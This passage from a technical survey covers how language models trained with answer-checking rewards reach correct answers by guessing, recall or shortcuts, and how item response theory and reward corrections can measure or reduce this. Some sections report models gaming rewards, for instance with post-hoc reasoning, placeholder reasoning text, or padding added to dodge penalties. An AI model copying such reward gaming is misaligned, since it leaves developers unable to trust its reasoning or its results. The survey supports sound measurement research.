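Flawed steps range from wild guesses to minor omissions. To find out how a model reached its correct answers, Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on mathematics problems with a 1-or-0 reward, then collected four responses to each of 170 test questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaws, and four PhD students revised the list and classified the responses.

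| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Goes through some confused steps, then suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
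| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that gives the maximum | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

One response contained three of these. The task was to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation. The model tried two simple pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining where it came from, which is the miracle step. It checked the pair only for n = 1 but claimed the pair worked for all n. Finally, it made a calculation error that did not affect the answer.

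Of the 131 flaws in the table, 21 are miracle steps, which come closest to lucky guesses. A model that divides by x without checking for zero has still worked the problem, and many teachers would take off one mark at most. The share of flawed solutions is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model guesses, and it can be even worse when the judge is strict. *FAPO* found that many models used as judges gave too much weight to trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. In a test by Ren and colleagues, a judge that looked for wrong steps flagged 53% of the correct solutions without a shortcut and passed 15% of those with one.

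To see whether stronger models have the same problem, Mang and colleagues gave 32 questions to four leading models of 2025 and checked the responses by hand. Among responses with correct answers, 4 of 29 were flawed for GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers picked only questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. In one question about two rectangles, for instance, four corners lie on one line in an unspecified order, and every model considered only one possible order. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes could not tell whether it had skipped a step or only left it out of the text.

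### Shortcuts on hard science questions

In the main study, Ren and colleagues look for "solution hacks", a narrower target than errors. A solution hack is a correct answer for which the model replaced an essential step of the problem with searching, guessing or recall. A shortcut counts only if it replaces a step that the problem was meant to test, it avoids the skill in question rather than using it in an unusual way, and the remaining reasoning does not establish the answer by itself. Trying out candidate roots is fine if trial is an accepted method and the model covers every candidate. Remembering a likely compound and checking it against one of the given facts is a hack if the model never rules out the alternatives.

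Researchers collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Three leading models voted on each solution, but no model voted on its own solutions. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam questions, counting right and wrong answers together.

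For training, the share of correct answers that contain shortcuts matters more, since only correct answers earn a reward. This share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. Between these extremes, it was only loosely related to accuracy. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 48.1%, and shortcuts in 21.0% of its correct answers, while GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of only 19.6% and a similar share of shortcuts, 19.0%.

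The flagged share also seems to depend on the kind of answer. It was 42% for mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 16% for PHYBench, a hard physics set that asks for formulas. A model can search through integers and check each one, which is much harder to do with formulas. The researchers treat this as a suggestion, since the sets differ in many other ways.

They describe all their figures as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. Those error rates don't quite support this, because they lead to an undercount only if the true share is above about 30%. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses, and Gemini's 8.2% could be entirely false alarms. The error rates come from a sample that deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so they won't hold exactly elsewhere, and the 2.2%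 on easy problems shows that false alarms can be much rarer. It still seems safer to read the figures for individual models as estimates that could be off in either direction.

Some of these shortcuts also justify the answer. In one example, the problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer correct. A developer worried about lucky guesses has no reason to penalise this method, though an examiner might object to it.

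### Probes that need no judge

Several other tests take less work and don't require deciding what counts as a flaw. They change what the model sees or how it may respond, then count how often it still gets the answer right.

The simplest method is to ask for the answer without any reasoning. Mang and colleagues made their model output only a final answer and collected its top 64 candidates with beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable continuations at each step. The correct answer was among the 64 for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the question set. It was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws.

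They think memorisation is the most likely explanation. The problems aren't easy for this model, which solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones in a single attempt even with reasoning. The answers are also hard to guess. Sixty-four different blind guesses would include the answer to an AIME problem only 6.4% of the time, and OlympiadBench answers include formulas, intervals and functions. If the model were mainly guessing or making rough estimates, its success rate should be much lower on OlympiadBench than on the AIME, but the two rates were about the same. If a problem and its answer were in the model's original training data, the model could recall the answer, fail to reconstruct the derivation, and skip straight to the answer.

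This is a good argument against blind guessing, but a weaker one against informed estimates. One AIME problem asks for how many stack sizes up to 2024 the second player can win a token-removal game, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 506, 1518 and 809, which are very close to a half, a third, two-thirds, a quarter, three-quarters and two-fifths of 2024. That looks more like a search for a plausible fraction than like memory. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for memorisation is only a correlation. Whether the model guessed or remembered matters in practice because a correction for chance does not account for recalled answers.

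For multiple-choice questions, a developer can hide the question and show the model only the options. Models do better than chance on this test, but for different reasons. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with the options soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question correctly. *BenchMarker* separates the two cases by also asking the model to reconstruct the missing question. More reasoning doesn't seem to help much. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that GPT-5 Mini wrote longer responses at higher effort settings but succeeded only slightly more often from the options alone.

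In the example of the pregnant woman, all four options are antibiotics, and nitrofurantoin is the only one that doctors use almost exclusively for bladder infections. A model could infer the question from that fact, and then answer it, without reading about the patient.

Shuffling the options tests for random choice more directly. A model that knows the answer should choose nitrofurantoin wherever it appears in the list, while a model that picked it at random will find it again one time in four. Suppose a share q of the correct answers rests on knowledge and the rest are uniform guesses among k options. The share that is correct again after shuffling is

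m = q + (1 − q)/k

so q = (m − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k). If 70% of correct answers to four-option questions survive, q is 60%, and the other 40% were guesses.

Partial knowledge makes this estimate less accurate. A model that always narrows the options to two and then picks one will be right again half the time, which the formula counts as one-third knowledge. The formula also counts recall as knowledge, because a model that recalls an answer will pick it after every shuffle. Shuffling therefore works best together with a judge. If the judge flags a rollout and the model's answer changes under repeated shuffling, the answer was probably a guess. If the answer never changes, the model either recalled it or made a harmless slip.

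Another probe is to tell the model that shortcuts earn no credit and allow it to abstain. Ren and colleagues tried this with three models on hard problems. In the strictest version of the prompt, they asked the model to name its method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and abstain if any key step was a guess. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models abstained on 22.5% of the problems. The 8.2-point drop is close to the 6.8 points that the panel of judges attributed to shortcuts under the ordinary prompt. It is slightly larger partly because the models also abstained on some problems they could have solved properly.

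### Reasoning written after the answer

All of these tests can miss a response that contains a valid derivation which the model did not use. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* looks for this by cutting the reasoning short. The researchers stop a response after its first k tokens, force an answer, and record the probability pₖ of the answer that the model originally gave. They compare pₖ with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning of T tokens, and average the difference over all cut-off points:

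CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the two chances of giving that answer. If the answer is as likely before the first word of reasoning as after the last, CIR is zero.

A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the reasoning text is enough to reach the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o mini, work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two replies agree. The test is lenient, because reasoning can pass without containing every step.

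They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and small algorithmic problems, with rewards for the final answer only. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In one extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, copied from the instructions in its prompt.

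To test whether the reasoning helped these models learn, the researchers repeated the training with a prompt requiring an immediate answer. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that answered immediately did about as well as those that reasoned, and on average 5 points better. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned finished 18 points ahead.

A model can have a low CIR without guessing. A network can do a fair amount of computation before it writes its first token, and on some of these puzzles it apparently learned to find the answer that way. The answer may then be reliable even though the text doesn't justify it. Reasoning can also be sufficient for an answer without influencing it, which is harder to spot because a judge would pass the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short would show that the answer was already fixed, but that test requires access to the model's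 probabilities, which a developer has during training and an outside auditor usually doesn't.

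## Estimating the chance of guessing with item response theory

Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, estimates guessing using only a record of which respondents answered which questions correctly, without the reasoning behind the answers. It gives every respondent an ability score and every question a curve that relates ability to the chance of a correct answer. Guessing appears at the low end of the curve, where respondents who can't solve the question still sometimes get it right.

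### The three-parameter model

The version with a term for guessing is the three-parameter logistic model, or 3PL. A respondent of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The last part, 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability grows. Analysts usually set the ability scale so that respondents' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

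Suppose the question about the pregnant woman has a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25.

| Ability θ | Logistic part | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.5% | 25.4% |
| −1 | 9.5% | 32.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 92.8% |

The parameter c is the chance floor, the probability that a very weak respondent answers correctly, here about 25%. The parameter b is the difficulty, the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is halfway between the floor and 100%, here 62.5%. The parameter a is the discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is. At θ = b the slope is a(1 − c)/4, so the probability rises at a rate of about 28 percentage points per unit of ability. With a = 0.5 the rate would be only about 9 points, and the question would hardly separate strong respondents from weak ones.

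*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the three-parameter model to a chapter by Birnbaum in Lord and Novick's 1968 book, *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*. The other standard reference is Lord's 1980 book on practical applications. Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model. If every question also has the same discrimination, the result is the one-parameter, or Rasch, model. In 1981 Barton and Lord added a fourth parameter, d, which caps the probability of a correct answer below 1 to allow for slips by strong respondents.

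### Why the floor is hard to estimate

Analysts usually expect c to be close to one over the number of options because they assume that the weakest respondents pick at random, which is often untrue. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that c can fall below the chance rate when a distractor attracts respondents. It can also exceed that rate, for example when weak respondents can rule out an option or have memorised the answer. For this reason, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe c as the probability that weaker models answer correctly "for unintended reasons", which covers more than guessing.

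Even a floor that is exactly 0.25 can be hard to see in the data. Here are two curves for an easy question, one with a floor and one without:

| Ability θ | a = 1, b = −2, c = 0.25 | a = 0.97, b = −2.4, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 33.9% | 17.5% |
| −3 | 45.2% | 35.8% |
| −1 | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| 0 | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 98.6% |

At abilities of −1 and above, the curves are practically identical, because a small change in difficulty makes up for the missing guessing floor. Only answers from very weak respondents could distinguish the curves, and if abilities follow a standard normal distribution, about one respondent in 740 has an ability below −3.

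Harder questions make c easier to estimate, but they still need many respondents. On the question about the pregnant woman, respondents with ability below −1.5 have almost no chance of knowing the answer, so their success rate is close to c. About seven out of 100 respondents are that weak. The standard error of a 25% success rate among seven respondents is 16 percentage points, so the data could hardly distinguish a c of 0.1 from a c of 0.4.

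Testing organisations deal with this partly by collecting many responses. Ormerod and Kim (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, fitted the 3PL to 13.88 million student responses from the College Board, an average of about 2,860 per question. They also trained a language model to predict the parameters of new questions. Its predictions correlated with the fitted values at 0.85 for difficulty but only 0.48 for c, so a question's text is a mediocre guide to the chance of guessing its answer.

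The simplest remedy is to fix c in advance. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (Sharpnack and Lo, 2026) does this for vocabulary questions from Duolingo's English test, because c is hard to separate from ability when the two are estimated together. It sets c to zero for questions where the test-taker types the missing letters of a word. For yes-or-no questions about whether a word is real, it tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts responses to questions left out of the fit. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets c to one over the number of options.

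A softer remedy is a prior, a starting belief that the data can change. For a four-option question, an analyst might use a prior equivalent to 20 imaginary weak respondents, five of whom answered correctly. If four of seven real weak respondents also answer correctly, the raw estimate is 57%, but the prior lowers it to (5 + 4)/(20 + 7), or 33%.

### Was a correct answer known or guessed?

The 3PL has a simple interpretation: a respondent either knows the answer or guesses. Write κ for the logistic part of the formula, the probability of knowing. Respondents who know are always right, and the rest are right with probability c, so

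P = κ + (1 − κ)c

which is the 3PL formula rearranged. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a correct answer was known is

κ / P = (P − c) / (P(1 − c))

If 20% of test takers know the answer and c = 0.25, another 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% guess it correctly. Then 40% answer correctly, half of them by guessing. The same calculation gives the previous section's estimate that about 32% of a model's correct answers on GPQA-Diamond were guesses.

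| Share who know | Known share of correct answers, c = 0.5 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 34% | 98% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% | over 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% | over 99% |
| 80% | 89% | 94% | 98% | over 99% |

A correct answer to a hard two-option question is therefore much weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct answer to an equally hard AIME question. The 3PL uses the same ratio to score ability. The best weight for a question at a given ability is a × κ/P, where a is the question's discrimination and κ/P is the probability that a correct answer was known.

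The curve doesn't prove that respondents behave this way. As in the shuffling test, partial knowledge counts partly as guessing, and recall counts as knowing. A model with a misconception, such as mistaking the bladder infection for a kidney infection, will be right less than a quarter of the time, so the formula would count some correct answers that came from knowledge as guesses.

### Fitting the model to language models

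To fit the 3PL, a developer needs a table with a row for each respondent, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. The respondents can be different language models or copies of one model saved at different points in training (checkpoints).

Land and Bikel use a two-stage fit that suits small pools of models. First they estimate the models' abilities with c fixed at 1/2 or 1/4, using only questions on which stronger models tend to do better. Then they hold the abilities fixed and fit each question separately, letting c take any value from 0 to 1. They applied a four-parameter model to 114 language models and about 19,000 questions. Their main aim was to find wrong answer keys, which stronger models are less likely to match. Of the 200 questions they ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys according to labels from a strong language model. This check is also useful before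 training, because a wrong key rewards wrong answers however well the model reasons.

Li and colleagues fitted the 3PL to a much larger pool of more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard. The fit carried over reasonably well to other kinds of model. When they left out all 321 models of one family, the error in predicting those models' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a random split. They had to remove the weakest 0.1% of models, whose near-zero scores made the fit unstable. Blind guessing on multiple-choice questions would score higher than that, so these models weren't guessing blindly and provide little information about c anyway.

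It is less clear that estimating c is worth the effort. Fei and colleagues compared item models on 189 language models and 31,554 multiple-choice questions. The 3PL was 82.3% accurate at predicting whether a language model would answer a question correctly, and the two-parameter model was 81.6% accurate. Li and colleagues found that estimating c clearly helped on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but had mixed results on four other benchmarks.

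Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that using c could make question selection worse. They used fitted item response models to choose the most informative half of the questions in small subject sets, then checked whether this half ranked models in the same order as the full set. For multiple-choice questions and models left out of the fit, the rank correlation was 0.778 when they used difficulty and discrimination from a 3PL fit, and 0.691 when they also used c. A random half gave about 0.7. With roughly 100 models, the estimates of c were probably too noisy to help.

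Still, questions with a high c in one language also tended to have a high c in translation, with an average correlation of about 0.36, so the estimates weren't pure noise. The correlation was almost the same for open-ended word problems, where blind guessing should rarely work. This suggests that c also reflects things other than blind guessing, perhaps correct answers reached through faulty work.

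A small pool may also contain less information than it seems to, because language models make similar mistakes. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) warns that models used as judges share training data, so correlated errors can make their agreement look more meaningful than it is. The same applies to models as respondents. If the answers of M respondents have an average correlation of r, after allowing for ability, they provide about as much information as M / (1 + (M − 1)r) independent respondents. Fifty checkpoints with r = 0.5 would provide about as much as two. Land and Bikel reduced the problem by choosing models whose answers had pairwise correlations below 0.8.

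One advantage of checkpoints is that the early ones supply the weak respondents needed to estimate c. But if the run trains on the same questions, later checkpoints may succeed by remembering answers, which will inflate their ability estimates. Sampling one model many times measures its success rate more precisely but doesn't add respondents. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to get more information from each respondent by using answer probabilities as well as whether the answers are correct.

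Using a single ability score can also distort c. Suppose a model is weak overall but good at chemistry. Its correct chemistry answers look like lucky guesses because its overall score is low, so the fit raises c for those questions. Land and Bikel found that models' abilities vary by subject. Reward models, which developers train to score responses, did better than their own average on tests of preference and worse on mathematics.

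Finally, models guess in different ways. Fei and colleagues therefore replace c with a fallback pattern for each model, which describes how often it picks each option position when a question is too hard for it. A model that picks D 40% of the time when it doesn't know the answer has a floor of 0.4 when the key is D and at most 0.2, on average, when the key is another letter. When training a single model, that model's own floor matters more than the average over a pool. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask the model for immediate answers without reasoning. With 64 samples per question, an estimate near 25% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The estimate includes recall and quick insight as well as guessing, but so does a fitted c to some extent.

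### Correcting rewards for a known error rate

The 3PL has the same form as the model of checker errors from the discussion of random and exploitable errors. If a share p of responses deserve a reward, the checker rewards a share

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p

where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate. With ρ⁺ = c, ρ⁻ = 0 and p = κ, this is the 3PL. The four-parameter model fits as well, with its ceiling d equal to 1 − ρ⁻.

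El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use this relationship to correct rewards during training. They replace each reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

which on average equals the reward that the response deserved. For blind guessing among four options, ρ⁺ is 0.25 and ρ⁻ is 0, so a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1/3. A guess then earns zero on average.

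Subtracting the group mean undoes most of this correction. The ρ⁺ in the numerator is the same for every rollout, so it cancels, and each advantage under Dr. GRPO is the uncorrected advantage multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻). El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all questions, so this factor is constant throughout the run. Their optimiser is also largely insensitive to the overall scale of updates, so the factor mainly strengthens the rewards relative to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

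They tested the method with reward models in place of answer checkers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training questions, altered half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted the reward model's mistakes. On GSM8K, a small Llama model trained with Dr. GRPO improved from 52.5% to 59.2% with the correction. Three other pairings of model and reward model gained between 2.3 and 4.5 percentage points. On programming tasks, the larger of two gains was from 9.0% to 10.5%.

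For the run with the largest gain, the error rates were 0.02 and 0.39, so the correction multiplied all advantages by 1.7. The larger advantages may have helped regardless of noise. In a test with simulated errors, a corrected run reached 71.0%, while training on clean rewards reached 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Another explanation is that the penalty was too strong in the uncorrected runs. Reducing the penalty by the same factor, without any correction, would distinguish these explanations.

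Original GRPO needs a different approach because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor too. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without noise. With this change, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. They also tried correcting the rewards while keeping the ordinary division, which should train almost exactly like uncorrected GRPO. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points in one case and rose by 0.8 in the other. They conclude from the fall that both parts of the method are necessary, but it more likely reflects variation between runs. If so, gains of two or three points are weak evidence that the method helps.

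The new divisor can make the problem of lucky guesses worse. The table applies the method to groups of eight rollouts on a four-option question, with ρ⁺ = 0.25. The last column shows a different correction, which multiplies GRPO's usual advantage by the probability that a correct answer was known rather than guessed, or by zero when the group's accuracy is no better than chance.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each, GRPO | Advantage of each, noise-corrected GRPO | Advantage of each, GRPO × chance it was known |
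|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | Extremely large | 0 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 4.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.87 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

When a group does no better than chance, the estimated variance of deserved rewards is close to zero or negative. The method replaces negative estimates with a small positive constant, and dividing by its square root produces a very large advantage. This happens because the method aims to reproduce GRPO without noise, and GRPO gives rare successes a lot of weight. The method doesn't check whether a particular success was deserved.

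The procedure for estimating error rates would also miss lucky guesses. An answer checker rejects every altered answer that no longer matches the key, so the measured ρ⁺ would be close to zero. To include guesses in ρ⁺, a developer would have to estimate it from c or from an audit of the reasoning.

### What a developer can do with a floor for each question

The floor c is a property of the question, so it can't distinguish between rollouts that give the same answer. In the group where three of eight rollouts choose D, the formula gives each of the three the same 44% chance that the answer was known rather than guessed, although one contains sound reasoning and another is a random pick. Telling them apart requires information beyond c and the rewards. The estimate can still help a developer choose questions or decide how much weight to give each one.

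When selecting questions, a developer could drop those on which the model does no better than the guessing floor, but a few rollouts aren't enough to judge this. A model guessing blindly among four options gets at least four out of eight right 11% of the time, and at least five right 3% of the time. With 64 rollouts, about 23 correct answers would rule out blind guessing with similar confidence. The model may learn to solve the dropped questions later in the run, so the developer would have to retest them. Given the results of Dhar and colleagues, a floor fixed by the answer format, or measured on the model itself, is probably safer than one fitted to a small pool.

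The noise model and the known-or-guessed formula lead to opposite weightings. Under Dr. GRPO, using c as a separate ρ⁺ for each question would double the weight of two-option questions and multiply that of four-option questions by 1.33, to make up for the signal that guessing hides. Using the last column of the table as a weight would instead reduce the influence of questions where successes are likely to be luck. This seems the better choice for someone worried about lucky guesses, and it barely changes the weight of open-ended questions. For example, if a model succeeds once in eight attempts on a question with c = 0.001, the probability that it knew the answer on that attempt is 99%. The discount has to be applied after standardisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

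Neither weighting changes whether training favours guessing or working on a given question, because each scales both advantages equally. A developer could instead discount only the correct answers and leave the penalties for wrong ones unchanged. In the earlier case, working succeeds 15% of the time, guessing succeeds 25%, and half the rollouts guess. The overall success rate of 20% is below the floor, so the discount removes all credit for correct answers. The expected advantages, before any division, become −0.15 for guessing and −0.17 for working. Training still favours guessing, though the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02.

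No published training run appears to use a reward built on the 3PL, so these uses are untested derivations. The closest method, in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), treats rollouts as the respondents and the criteria for a good response as the test questions. A judge decides which criteria each rollout meets, and a two-parameter item model turns the pattern of verdicts into a quality score, which GRPO uses as the rollout's reward. On average over four datasets, models trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than models trained on a weighted sum of points, but each condition had only one run. The item model has no guessing parameter, but the method does give each rollout its own score, because each rollout is judged on many criteria.

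### Response time and reasoning length

Test theory also uses response times to flag individual guesses. On a computer-based test, some examinees answer in a second or two, before they could have read the question. In 1997, Schnipke and Scrams modeled response times as a mixture of this rapid guessing and ordinary problem solving. Wise and DeMars built the idea into item response theory in 2006. Their effort-moderated model applies the 3PL to responses slower than a threshold and gives faster ones a constant chance of success, one over the number of options, so a rapid correct answer provides no information about ability.

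The number of tokens in the reasoning is an obvious substitute for response time. Suppose half the correct answers to a question are known, as in the 20% example. If 60% of correct guesses but only 10% of known answers have fewer than 50 tokens of reasoning, the probability that a correct answer was known is 14% when the reasoning is that short and 69% when it is longer. Unlike c, this probability can differ between rollouts in the same group, so GRPO's standardisation would not cancel a correction based on it.

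A developer can check from the logs whether length separates guesses from answers the model worked out. If it does, short responses to a given question should be correct at about the chance rate, and longer ones more often. If short responses do much better than chance, they probably reflect recall or a question that needs little reasoning. The developer has to compare responses to the same question, because easy questions tend to get short responses.

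A length threshold will count guesses that come after long effort as solutions. Rapid guessing in students mostly means they aren't trying, but a model may write 2,000 tokens, make no progress, and then pick a letter. The 3PL floor includes such guesses but can't identify which responses they are.

Using length in the reward is riskier than using it for measurement. If short correct answers earned less, the model could learn to add filler before guessing, much as Zhang and colleagues' model evaded the penalty on early answers. A student who waits before guessing loses time, but extra tokens don't reduce a model's reward unless the developer penalises length. A length penalty would prevent the padding, but it would also restore the advantage of short guesses.

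## Writing questions that are harder to guess

A developer can also lower the chance floor before training starts by changing the questions. They can drop multiple-choice questions, remove the options and ask for the answer itself, add options, or replace weak distractors with better ones. Published training recipes differ on which method is best, and some leave the questions as they are.

### Dropping the questions or removing the options

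*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a reasoning model. The researchers excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions because a model can too easily get them marked correct with wrong reasoning. For general questions, they also asked a model to guess each answer without reasoning, and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. With random guesses, this filter would remove most four-option questions but very few questions with a thousand possible answers.

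*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports that ByteDance converted its multiple-choice questions to fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to rule out guessing. The company also altered some mathematics problems so that the answers were integers, which are easy to check. Small integers are also easy to guess, so in a test set it built, the company avoided trivial answers such as numbers that already appear in the problem.

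In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) removed the answer options from MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. They discarded questions that make no sense without options, and open questions with answers longer than ten words. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.87% on seven benchmarks after training on open questions only, and 55.66% after training on a mixture of formats. Akter and colleagues suggest that the open format helped by removing the reward for guessing. The evidence is modest, because the gain averaged only 0.8 points on the five general benchmarks and 2.3 on the two mathematics benchmarks, one of which has just 40 questions.

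Removing the options makes answers harder to check. The question about the pregnant woman, for example, becomes "What is the best treatment?" A model might answer "Macrobid", a brand name for nitrofurantoin, and a program that compares strings would reject it. The open question also allows fosfomycin, which wasn't among the original options but which doctors also use for bladder infections in pregnancy.

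*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) therefore converts a question only if it has a unique answer without the options. For example, it excludes questions that ask which statement is false and questions with "all of the above" as an option. The question about the pregnant woman would probably stay multiple-choice under these rules.

A checker that wrongly rejects a quarter of correct answers weakens the training signal as much as blind guessing among four options, according to the earlier formula for checker errors. Wrong rejections don't reward guessing, but conversion still needs a fairly good checker. ByteDance uses a language model to check whether two answers are equivalent. On 456 answers chosen because they were hard to judge, the first version of this checker was right 82.7% of the time. A version that reasons before deciding was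 right 99.3% of the time but used much more computing power.

*Lingshu* (2025) describes a medical model that also reads images. Its developers converted questions whose answers are words or phrases, but kept a balance between the two formats. They also cut yes-or-no questions to 5% of the data.

### Recipes that keep the options

Zhang and colleagues used a version of their multiple-choice exam questions with more than four options, such as the original six for the pregnant woman's question. Their model still learned to state the answer at the start of its reasoning. They suspected that the small number of possible answers was the cause, because they knew of no such behaviour in mathematics or programming.

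Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed on unaltered multiple-choice questions. The smaller model, which started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, improved from 58.7% to 76.2% on MedQA, the set of board exam questions that includes the pregnant woman's case. On MedXpertQA, a much harder medical set, it improved from 13.0% to 22.1%. All the tests had a fixed set of answers, so they don't measure how well the model would handle open questions.

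Liu and colleagues selected questions by source instead of changing them. They left out PubMedQA, whose yes-or-no training questions a program had generated from research abstracts. Doubling the number of PubMedQA questions from 1,200 to 2,400 left average accuracy at about 56%, while doubling the number of MedQA questions raised it from 59.0% to 59.9%. They attribute the difference to PubMedQA's questions being noisy and uninformative. The higher chance of guessing correctly may also have contributed, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

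*OmniReasoner* (2026) converts questions in the opposite direction, from open questions about videos to four-option questions, and tries to remove clues from the options. All four must be nearly the same length, and the right answer can't be the longest or the shortest. A second model then attempts each question without the video, and the developers discard any that it solves with high confidence.

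### How flawed reasoning reaches the right option

Guo and colleagues, in their study of multiple-choice questions for RLVR, argue against discarding the options. Distractors written by experts reflect common mistakes, so they can show a model where its reasoning goes wrong. To study their effect, the paper splits the probability of a reward into two parts:

P(reward) = P(sound) × P(right | sound) + P(flawed) × P(right | flawed)

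Here "sound" and "flawed" refer to the reasoning, and "right" to the answer. The second product is the spurious reward rate. The study then models how often flawed reasoning leads to the right answer:

P(right | flawed) = (1 − λ)h + λ/n

The number of options is n, and λ is the weight of random guessing. The remaining weight goes to h, the chance that a model with flawed reasoning prefers the right option anyway, for example because the distractors are obviously wrong. (The paper writes s for h.)

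Suppose λ is 0.5 and h is 0.4. Flawed reasoning then succeeds 32.5% of the time with four options and 25% with ten. Keeping four options but improving the distractors until h is 0.1 lowers the rate to 17.5%. With distractors that good, even a two-option question has a rate of 30%, slightly below the 32.5% for four options with weak distractors. But better distractors can't reduce the λ/n term, because the content of the options doesn't affect a model that picks a letter at random.

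### Training with two to ten options

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the number of options using 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They deleted distractors at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained two models from 2024 separately on each version of about 8,000 questions, then tested every trained model on all versions of the remaining questions. Like Dr. GRPO, their training method doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation.

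| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, 2-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, 10-option test | Qwen2-7B, 2-option test | Qwen2-7B, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 72.2% | 48.6% |
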